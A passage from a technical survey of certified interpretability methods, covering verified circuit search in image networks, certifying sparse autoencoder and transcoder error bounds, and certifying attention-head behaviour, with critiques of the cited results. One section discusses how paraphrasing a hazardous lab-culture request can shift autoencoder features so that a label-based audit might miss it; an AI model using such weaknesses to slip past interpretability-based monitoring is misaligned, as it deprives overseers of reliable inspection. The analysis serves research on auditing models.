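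The choice of patch can change whether a set of neurons appears to affect a model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, using multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, but replacing their values with those from other questions hardly changed it. The neurons had almost the same values on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depends on. There was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

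### Agreement over a region

Let f be the full network and C a circuit, and write f_C(z | α) for the circuit's output on the input z when the removed components have the values α. Hadad and colleagues start from a few images x₁, …, x_k and surround each with a small ball, which contains every image whose pixels all differ from the original's by at most ε. Let Z be all these balls together. The circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed α such as all zeros,

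|f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Patching robustness keeps the images fixed and varies the removed components instead:

|f_C(x_j | α) − f(x_j)| ≤ δ for every x_j and every α in H(Z).

Here H(Z) contains every combination of values that the removed components take when the full network runs on some image in Z.

A circuit in the two-neuron network from the first section, ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), can match the network at a data point and still fail both tests. The circuit that keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero outputs 1 at x = 1, as the network does. But a ball of radius 1.2 around this point includes x = −0.2, where the network outputs 0.4 and the circuit outputs 0, so the circuit is not input-robust for δ = 0.3. It is not patching-robust either, because the second neuron's value at x = −0.2 is 0.2, and patching that into the run on x = 1 raises the circuit's output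 to 1.4.

A circuit can also pass one test and fail the other. If a neuron always outputs 5, replacing that value with zero may change the network's output a great deal, while patching in the neuron's value from another input changes nothing. Yavuz's neurons were nearly constant, like this one.

### Running the network and the circuit side by side

A verifier normally takes one network, but these properties compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which takes a single shared input and returns both outputs. They then use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to check whether any image in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

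The network and the circuit share the same input, so the verifier can propagate the linear bounds for both outputs back to the same pixels, where common terms cancel. Bounding the network and the circuit separately would lose their shared dependence on the pixels, as interval arithmetic does.

For patching robustness, one half runs the full network on a varying image z, and the other runs the circuit on the fixed image x_j. Extra connections copy the values of the removed components from the full network into the circuit. The verifier compares the circuit's output with f(x_j), which is calculated in advance. A three-branch version tests both properties at once, with one branch supplying the patched values, another running the full network, and the third running the circuit.

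### Removing components one at a time

The search begins with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each component, the verifier tries to prove that the circuit would still agree with the full network without it. The search removes the component only if the proof succeeds, so the final circuit comes with a proof of agreement. Each proof attempt has a time limit, usually 45 seconds, and the component stays if time runs out. A slow verifier can therefore leave the circuit larger than necessary without making the proof of agreement invalid.

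Whether the circuit is as small as it could be is a separate question, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example has six components and two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The network combines all six components with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x2. A removed component counts as 0. A circuit agrees with the network if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

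| Grade | What must be true of an agreeing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks agreement | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks agreement | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks agreement | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No agreeing circuit has fewer components | v1 |

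In the circuit of v1, v2 and v3, the components v2 and v3 cancel. Removing only one of them leaves an uncancelled x1, but removing both leaves v1, which is sufficient by itself. The circuit of v2 and v4 computes x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2 = x2, which neither component can compute alone. Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as their example of the weakest grade, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one component changes its output. The full network is a clearer example, since v6 can be removed but v1 cannot.

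Here the greedy search can remove v6, but after that no single removal is safe. Whatever order it tries the components in, it returns five of them, although one would be enough.

Stronger forms of minimality generally require more queries. For a network with 34 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 6 queries, while one greedy pass takes 34. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take up to 595 queries, because a component that was essential on the first pass may become removable after others are removed, so the search must repeat its passes until it can't remove any more.

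### When adding a component cannot break agreement

The greedy search gets stuck because adding a component can break agreement. The circuit with v1 alone matches the network, but the circuit with both v1 and v2 does not. A test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that agrees with the network never breaks the agreement.

With a monotonic test, one greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller circuit that also passes the test, and let c be a component of the final circuit that the smaller one lacks. When the search considered removing c, the circuit without c still contained the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity it would have passed and the search would have removed c.

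Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under three conditions. First, it must require agreement for every combination of an input in a region Z and a patch from a region Z′. Second, Z′ must include Z. Third, the network's activations over Z′ must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if some components take their values from one image in Z′ and the rest take theirs from another, a third image in Z′ must produce exactly that mixture. These conditions are enough because a component put back into the circuit computes its own value instead of receiving a patched one. By the third condition, some image in Z′ produces this value together with the remaining patched values, so the test of the smaller circuit has already covered that combination.

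That third condition is very demanding. Another of the paper's examples is a network with three neurons that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1. If the circuit keeps only the third neuron and the first two are patched with their values from another input z′, those values cancel and the circuit agrees exactly with the network. If the first neuron is then added back to the circuit, it computes x while the second still has the value z′, so the output becomes 2x − z′, which can be wrong by 1. Adding the neuron breaks the agreement because it lets the first two neurons take different values, which no input to the real network can produce.

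The condition is even harder to meet in deeper networks, because each layer determines the next. If all the first layer's activations come from one image and a second-layer neuron's activation comes from another, no image produces that combination unless the neuron has the same value on both. Read literally, the condition requires every neuron after the first layer to be constant over the region, which is hardly ever true of a useful network. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the condition in their experiments. The proofs of agreement don't depend on it, but the guarantee of subset-minimality does.

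Their method for finding the smallest circuit also assumes that the test is monotonic. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks agreement. Under that assumption, every agreeing circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that meets this condition is a smallest circuit. If the method has found only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest collection that covers them is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The 34-neuron network has 6,579 groups of up to three components, and the researchers checked such groups for 50 images. In some runs, the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound.

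### Results on four image networks

The main experiments used four networks. One classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and is 95.2 per cent accurate. Another classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a third recognises German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value from pictures of a runway. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three images, which for the classifiers all came from the same class. They compared the certified search with one that checked each removal only on those three images. Both searches set removed components to zero.

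| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

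All the certified circuits held, as certification guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to find. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the check of the sampled circuit timed out.

The low success rates of the sampled circuits show that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby images. The comparison did not include a search that also tried perturbed images, or one that attacked each candidate circuit before accepting it, so it doesn't rule out sampling.

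A certified circuit can still choose a different class from the full network, because the test for the three classifiers bounds only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 points, or 5 for traffic signs. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat 8 points for "cat" and 5 for "dog". A circuit that gives it 6.5 for "cat" and 7 for "dog" passes, although it picks the wrong animal. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring all ten scores to stay within 4 points of the network's. The certified circuits then averaged 28.1 of the 34 neurons, which is not much of a simplification. When they instead required the circuit to keep at least half of the correct digit's original lead over the runner-up, the average was 12.0 neurons.

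Circuits also get larger as the region grows. When ε rose from 0.005 to 0.05 on MNIST, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons, and the share of sampled circuits that held fell from 46 per cent to zero. For TaxiNet, circuits needed an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters even at an ε of 0.01.

Some of this growth comes from the verifier rather than the network. The 34 MNIST neurons include ten outputs, one per digit, and nine of these can't affect the correct digit's score. An ideal verifier would always allow their removal, leaving at most 25 neurons. The average was 28.8, so α,β-CROWN failed to prove some harmless removals safe. A likely cause is that linear bounds don't fully cancel two copies of the same undecided ReLU, as in the earlier example where the bound on their difference was 1/2 instead of 0.

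### Patches from nearby images

In the patching experiments, the certified search had to cover every value that the removed components could take over a small ball of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with ones that patched with zeros or averages, then tested all the resulting circuits over the same ball.

| Network | Size, zeros | Held | Size, averages | Held | Size, certified | Time, certified |
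|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 circuits kept about nine tenths of the network under a much stricter tolerance of 0.1. The check of the zero or average circuits timed out in 31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 cases, which the table leaves out.

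On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller than the others, even though their guarantee is stronger. This is probably because the values patched in for removed components come from images almost identical to the original. A removed component then keeps nearly its original value, whereas replacing it with a zero or an average erases the information it carried about the image. The certified MNIST circuits averaged 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. At a radius of zero, every circuit would pass, including an empty one.

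An empty circuit passed once in the experiments that combined both tests. If every component takes its value from a neighbouring image, the circuit outputs the network's own score for that image, so it passes whenever that score varies little enough across the ball. Hadad and colleagues excluded the result as vacuous, but the same effect presumably helps larger circuits pass too. Interchange interventions with unrelated source images are a stricter test in this respect, although they cover only the images that someone tries.

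### What a matching circuit leaves unexplained

A certified circuit identifies components that are sufficient for a score under a given patching rule, but not what any of them computes. Even a circuit that matches perfectly can have many interpretations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute "exclusive or". On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

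Hadad and colleagues briefly try to interpret one filter. For one picture of a bird, the certified CIFAR-10 circuit contained a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. An adversarial perturbation of the picture was concentrated below the bird, and of the four first-layer filters in the certified circuit, only this one responded strongly and positively there. They suggest that the filter may help stabilise the output, which is a reasonable guess from one image, but the certificate does not test it.

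A proof that a circuit matches the classifier also doesn't show that it is the only circuit that does. The six-component example has five subset-minimal circuits: v1 alone, and any pair that combines v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for circuits that identify who received an object in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and penalised overlap with circuits already found. They obtained two that were both 100 per cent accurate on the task but shared only 4.1 per cent of their combined connections. An auditor who certified one such circuit and found nothing alarming in it would still not have examined the other.

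Each certificate is also specific to the three images used to produce it, and another three might give a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a different guarantee. They rerun a circuit search many times on random subsets of the examples, keep the components that nearly every run selects, and leave undecided those on which the runs disagree. With high statistical confidence, the decisions they do make would stay the same if a limited number of examples were added, deleted or replaced. The method works on GPT-2 as well as on image models. However, a stable circuit may still disagree with the network on untested inputs.

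The largest network that Hadad and colleagues searched had 72 filters, and the greedy method needs a verification query for each component. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reached the scale of GPT-2 by changing the model so that a solver could check it. Somani replaced the activation function and the attention formula, removed the normalisation steps, and substituted short programs for some attention heads. The resulting circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver proved that it makes the same choice as a simple reference program on 1,280 fixed prompts, and that small changes to its final activations never alter the choice. The attention step needs no further interpretation because a program directs it. But the proof applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. For the similar task of matching brackets,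 the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

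## Certifying the sparse networks used to read language models

A few neurons can provably reproduce a model's answer and still be hard to interpret. In a language model, a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often train a sparser, more readable replacement network to stand in for part of the model, and interpret that instead. Their explanation applies to the model only as far as the replacement matches the part it replaces. Two papers from September 2026 try to extend such explanations from single inputs to whole sets of activations. One bounds the error of replacement networks, and the other covers attention, which researchers can interpret without a replacement.

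### What a replacement network leaves out

Let h be the activation vector of one token at some layer. A sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce h:

SAE(h) = W_dec·φ(W_enc·h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

A transcoder has the same form but its own weights. It takes the input x of a layer's MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

TC(x) = W_dec·φ(W_enc·x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x).

The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, turns the vector into a much longer list of features. The function φ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder, W_dec and b_dec, turns the rest back into a vector of the original length. In GPT-2, h has 768 numbers, and the replacement networks discussed below have 24,576 features. Some use ReLU for φ, while others use TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. To interpret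 the original model on some input, a researcher reads the labels of the active features.

The error term e is the part that the replacement fails to reproduce, which is e = h − SAE(h) for a sparse autoencoder and e = MLP(x) − TC(x) for a transcoder. It has no labeled features, so the explanation omits any information the model stores there. Adding e back as a constant makes the replacement exact on the input used to compute it, but e changes from input to input.

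This error can greatly change a model's output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations at one layer of Llama-3-8B with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the later layers run as usual. The model's top next-token prediction stayed the same 67 per cent of the time when the replacement was at layer 30, close to the output, but only 0.8 per cent of the time at layer 4. These figures may overstate the effect, because the experiment imposed the same TopK rule on every autoencoder, whatever rule it was trained with.

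Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a statistical upper bound on the original model's average loss. The bound is the sum of the model's loss with the reconstruction, the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and allowances for sampling error and for features missing from the calibration data. They call the bound informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. At layer 30 it was 7.9 bits with 10,000 samples. At the four layers they tested between 4 and 16, no amount of data would bring it below 16.97. Because it bounds an average, it could be low even if the autoencoder always dropped a feature that an auditor needed.

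Sensible labels for a sparse network's features don't show that the network is faithful to the part of the model it replaces. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), sparse autoencoders are among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### How far the active features can change

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined nine replacement networks for models from five families. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked an ambiguous word in each, and recorded the activations at that word for several paraphrases of the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence.

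They then compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of 20 that share s features have an overlap of s/(40 − s). The table gives the overlap at the worst layer of each model.

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
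| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

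An overlap of 0.27 means that the two sets share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means that they share about two.

These overlaps come from a search over a box of activations, not from the paraphrased sentences themselves. Ladner and Althoff built the box from the smallest and largest value of each activation across the paraphrases, then used an attack to search for the point in it with the lowest overlap. A box contains many combinations of activations that no paraphrase produces. For example, if two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), a feature that computes ReLU(h1 − h2) is off for both, but the box also contains (1, 0), where the feature is on. The real paraphrases therefore probably changed fewer features than the table suggests.

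The paper's main example has the same limitation. It paraphrases "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" by replacing "someone" with "somebody". For the original sentence, four of the eight most active features of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder concern biology, including one for mould growth. The attack found a point in the box where none of those four was in the top eight, so an auditor who relied on the feature labels might miss a dangerous request. But Ladner and Althoff do not report which features the sentence with "somebody" activates.

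### Bounding the replacement's error

Stable features are not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement with large constants could keep the same harmless features active on every input, so its overlap would always be 1 whatever the model was doing. They therefore also bound how far the replacement can differ from the model.

Let H be a set of activation vectors, such as one of the boxes above. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on H if, for every h in H, no entry of h − SAE(h) is larger than δ in absolute value. For a transcoder, the condition applies to MLP(x) − TC(x). The smallest such δ, written δ*, is usually too hard to compute, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from both sides. An attack searches H for a point with a large error, and any error it finds is a lower bound on δ*. A verifier proves that no point in H has an error above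 some value, which is an upper bound.

For example, suppose h is a single number between −1 and 1, and the autoencoder has one feature and outputs ReLU(h). It reproduces every positive h exactly, so a test at h = 0.5 finds no error. An attack that tries h = −0.8 finds an error of size 0.8, which shows that δ* is at least 0.8. A verifier that uses linear bounds can prove that the error h − ReLU(h) lies between −1 and 1/2, so δ* is at most 1. The error reaches size 1 at h = −1, so δ* is exactly 1.

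Verification is practical despite the long list of features because a replacement network has only one hidden layer. Once the verifier has chosen a line for each feature, it can multiply the encoder, the slopes of the lines and the decoder into one matrix, which for GPT-2 has only 768 rows and columns. For each sentence and layer, it then searches for the smallest δ it can prove. This took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

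At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, which is about as much as the paraphrases shifted the model's own activations. The error grew in later layers and was generally larger for the transcoders, which must approximate a computation rather than reconstruct their input. The attack's lower bound rose along with the verifier's upper bound, so loose verification does not explain the whole increase. Part of the increase may come from the scale of the activations, because δ is measured in their raw units and they are often larger in later layers.

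The other models showed the same increase with depth. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds on δ* were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 for major ones. The bounds are far apart because this autoencoder uses TopK, so whether it keeps a feature depends on all the others. For major paraphrases, the verifier could not determine whether TopK would keep or drop 131,037 of the 131,072 features.

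A small δ at an early layer does not guarantee that the replacement preserves the model's output. In Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers. The last layers had smaller initial errors, which grew little. Because δ measures only the error at the layer itself, using the replacement may still do the most damage at the layers with the smallest certified errors.

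### Training a replacement to be certifiable

Replacement networks normally learn to reproduce activations from ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff instead retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder by computing, at each training step, a set that encloses every error the autoencoder could make over the box. The method then adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the error at the box's centre and the size of this set. They compared this with adversarial training, which also trains on the worst points an attack can find but does not bound the error elsewhere in the box.

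This verification-aware training reduced the certified δ by about 90 per cent. It also made the autoencoder sparser, lowering the average number of active features on the original sentences from 74.4 to 13.9, but slightly worsened its reconstruction of those sentences.

Even so, the median certified δ was about 50, while no activation in the median box at this layer is more than 0.69 from the centre. A replacement that ignored its input and always returned the centre of the sentence's box would therefore achieve a δ of 0.69, though it would explain nothing and would need a different constant for each sentence. The retrained autoencoder may do much better than 50 on real inputs, but the certificate does not prove that it does.

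The benefit also depends on the size of the box. In another experiment, Ladner and Althoff let every activation vary by the same amount:

| Allowed change | Original, median δ | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

For the smallest change, both kinds of training almost tripled the bound, presumably because they made the ordinary reconstruction worse. The values in the last row are far too large to be useful, partly because the search starts δ at 100 and doubles it until a proof succeeds.

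### Whose fault is a changed feature?

The verifier can also prove that some features stay in the top 20. It computes the range of each feature's value over the box, before φ is applied. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. At layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test, even after retraining. The retrained autoencoder often has fewer than 20 active features, so some of its original top 20 may have been inactive.

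Ladner and Althoff suggest that GPT-2 is partly responsible, because it changed its prediction of the next token on 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. If the model treats two sentences differently, a faithful replacement should too, and keeping the same features would be a mistake. This is a fair point, but GPT-2 kept its prediction on the other 79 per cent. The 21 per cent was also measured on actual paraphrases, whereas the features had to persist at every point in a box.

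There is also evidence that the replacement can be at fault. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny input changes could manipulate an autoencoder's features without notably affecting the model's own activations. To separate the two causes in a particular case, a researcher needs to measure how much the model changed and bound the replacement's error more tightly than a δ of 50.

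Even a tight δ would leave two gaps. First, a replacement may have no feature for some dangerous concept, and then no label would reveal it. Second, each certificate covers only one layer, using a box built from activations that Ladner and Althoff observed there. They did not propagate the set of possible inputs through the model, so an untested paraphrase is not guaranteed to stay inside the box at layer 6.

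They propose to close this second gap by verifying each block of the model separately. If every possible output of each block lies inside the next block's box, the certificates can be combined to cover the model from the input to the last layer. The boxes are currently too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them would further loosen the already loose bounds on δ, so the model may need retraining to keep its activations within narrower ranges.

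### Certifying what an attention head looks at

Attention is easier to read than an MLP because its weights show directly how much each token draws on every other. Researchers often describe an attention head by the tokens it attends to on a few examples. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to extend such descriptions to every input in a small neighbourhood. They let each number in the vectors that represent the input tokens change by up to ε, and ask three questions about a head:

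1. Do the same k tokens always receive the most attention?
2. Do certain chosen tokens always receive at least a given share of the attention between them?
3. How far can the entropy of the attention weights vary, in other words, how concentrated or spread out can the attention become?

The method keeps some relationships exact that simpler bounds lose, such as the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first of three tokens receives a weight of at least 0.45, the second at most 0.5 and the third at least 0.2. From the first two bounds alone, the second token could receive more weight than the first. But the first and third together receive at least 0.65, which leaves at most 0.35 for the second, so the first always receives more.

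Attention scores are also products of two vectors that both depend on the input. Where possible, the method represents these products exactly as quadratic expressions instead of approximating them with linear bounds. It also uses the fact that the outputs of the model's normalisation step average zero.

For later layers, the method approximates all preceding layers with a single linear function around the original input and adds a remainder to cover the error. The table shows how often the method certified that the most-attended token stays the same. The attack column gives the share of cases in which an attack failed to change that token.

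| Model | Parameters | Layer | ε | Certified | Survived attack | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | 1,218 | First | 0.02 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 72.5% |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | First | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |

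Zhang and colleagues also certified GPT-2's next-token prediction through all 12 layers. They succeeded for 92 per cent of 50 inputs when ε was 0.001, and for 40 per cent when it was 0.002.

Wang and colleagues (2023) described two first-layer heads in GPT-2 as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. Of 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 did this in all of them and head 1 in 36. With an ε of 0.0005, the method certified that head 10's most-attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences, but it could certify this for head 1 in only one. The original description therefore seems much more robust for head 10. However, the heads already differed on the unchanged sentences, so the difference was visible without certification, contrary to what the paper suggests.

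A stable attention head can be unimportant. In a toy model with two heads, trained to find a marked token, the less stable head was more useful because its attention followed the token. Over 20 training runs, average accuracy under attack was 84.5 per cent after removing the more stable head, compared with 78.5 per cent after removing the head selected using a standard gradient-based measure.

There is good reason to doubt that all these certificates are sound, because beyond the first layer the method estimates the remainder from a sample of nearby points and multiplies it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified two GPT-2 predictions that an attack then changed. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, after which their attacks found no more failures among the certified predictions, but this doesn't prove that none exist. They also have a provable bound on the remainder,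 but in a four-layer toy model it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other, because a sound method can't certify more cases than survive an attack. In the first layer of GPT-2, the method certified the attention share of the chosen tokens in 95.4 per cent of cases, but attacks left it intact in only 89.0 per cent. When ε was 0.005, 85.4 per cent were certified and 44.8 per cent survived. The paper presents this as an advantage of the method, but if the figures are right, many of the certificates are false. The last layer of the four-layer toy model has a similar discrepancy for the most-attended token, with 85 per cent certified and 80 per cent surviving.

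The neighbourhoods are also very small. In BERT-tiny, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary, so no neighbourhood of this size contains a sentence with a different word. Zhang and colleagues tried larger sets built from five paraphrases, but only in BERT-tiny's first layer. They could certify the most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 per cent for the other, depending on the paraphrases.

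## How the guarantees, the failures and the repairs compare

The table lists the main claim in each of the eight cases. The last column gives the largest model that researchers have applied that kind of method to.

| Case | Simpler object | Claim | Inputs covered | Internal steps | Check | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged neurons | Smaller network | Its output is never below the original's | All allowed inputs | Not covered | General proof, then a verifier | Digit classifier, 512 hidden neurons |
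| Bound propagation | Ranges or lines around each neuron | The property holds | All allowed inputs, often close to one image | Ranges only | Computed bounds and case splits | VGG-16, 138 million parameters |
| Equality algorithm | Short algorithm | Matching swaps have the same effect | Sampled pairs | Covered for aligned variables | Swaps through a rotation | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Flexible alignments | Any algorithm for the task | Matching swaps have the same effect | Sampled pairs | Covered in name, but possibly vacuous | Swaps through a flexible map | Llama-3.1-8B |
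| 2-SAT transformer | Three-step algorithm | Steps and outputs match with high probability | Random formulas | Covered | Sampling with error limits | Two-layer transformer |
| Maximum of four | Interpretation plus a worst-case allowance | Accuracy is at least a stated value | All 16.8 million sequences | Used in the proof, but not certified | Calculation from the weights | One-layer transformer |
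| Image circuits | Subset of components | Scores agree within a tolerance | Small balls around three images | Which parts suffice, not what they do | Verifier | Classifier with 72 filters |
| Sparse replacements | Sparse network for one layer | Its error stays below a limit | A box of activations | One layer's values, not their meaning | Verifier | Gemma 2 2B |

The methods that cover every input in a stated set reveal little about what the network computes internally, and those that examine its internal steps mostly rely on samples. One exception is the hand-built equality network, which was small enough for researchers to try every swap. Intervention tests can also be run on much larger models, because a swap takes only a few ordinary runs of the network.

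### Proving too little and accepting too much

When a sound method fails, it usually fails to prove something true, and the user can see that it failed. The verifier runs out of time, returns "unknown" or a spurious counterexample, or gives a bound too weak to use, such as the accuracy bound of 0.000003 for transformers that were almost always right. The user may not know whether the problem lies in the network or the method, but is unlikely to be reassured by the result.

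When an intervention test accepts a wrong explanation, it gives a high score, just as it does for a right one, so the user has no warning of the error. This happened when flexible maps aligned an equality algorithm with a random network, and also with the false carry in Llama's addition.

Measuring the score more precisely does not solve this problem. Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 on naming who received an object. The test restores a circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt and measures how much of the right name's lead returns. A circuit of 3 attention heads recovered 96.4 per cent and one of 13 heads 97.2 per cent, each to within about half a percentage point. These scores hardly distinguish a short explanation from one four times as long. Asiaee notes that the method estimates a score reliably but cannot establish that the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure.

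Both kinds of method can also fail in the other direction. A software bug can make a verifier accept a false claim, and a weak specification can make a valid proof worthless, as when the empty circuit passed. An alignment search can miss an alignment that exists, as it did with the left equality.

### Refining a network to explain a prediction

Counterexample-guided refinement is the standard repair for a sound method that proves too little. A spurious counterexample triggers the refinement, each step leaves fewer neurons merged, and the process is guaranteed to stop, at the latest when it reaches the full network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use this process to find which parts of an input are enough to determine a prediction.

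A set of pixels is sufficient if holding their values fixed keeps the network's answer the same, however the other pixels change within a distance ε. The whole image is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a minimal set, which would stop being sufficient if it lost any one pixel. Like the search for image circuits, the standard method tries to remove one item at a time. If a verifier proves that the remaining pixels are sufficient, the method lets the removed pixel vary from then on.

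The pixel search needs only one pass, unlike the circuit search. Freeing pixels only adds inputs that the verifier must cover, so if the search cannot free a pixel early, it cannot free it later. One pass still takes 784 queries for a handwritten digit and 1,024 for a small colour photograph, all on the full network.

Bassan and colleagues try each query on a reduced network first. They build it with Ladner and Althoff's method of replacing neurons with intervals. For each pixel, the algorithm works as follows:

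1. Check whether the rest of the set is sufficient on the reduced network. If it is, free the pixel.
2. Otherwise, take a counterexample and run the original network on it. If the original's answer changes too, keep the pixel in the explanation for good.
3. If the original's answer does not change, the counterexample is spurious. Restore some of the removed neurons and return to step 1.

The first network keeps 10 per cent of the neurons, and each refinement adds another 10 per cent. Queries get harder as more pixels vary, so the search does not go back to a smaller network for the next pixel.

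Sufficiency carries over because the reduced network outputs a range for each class, and the original's score always lies within it. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the original must choose the predicted class too. As long as refinement removes no new neurons, it only narrows these ranges, so a sufficient set remains sufficient. Minimality is not guaranteed to carry over, because a minimal set for the reduced network may include pixels that the original does not need.

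The paper's example has the input (0, 1, 1), and each feature can vary between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons are

h1 = h2 = 2x1 + 2x2 + x3 and h3 = x1 + x2 + 5x3.

Class 1 scores 2h1 + h2 + h3, and class 2 scores h1 + h2 + 5h3 + 10. Suppose only x3 keeps its value of 1. The first two neurons then lie between 1 and 5 and the third between 5 and 7, so class 1 scores between 8 and 22 and class 2 between 37 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, which proves that x3 is sufficient.

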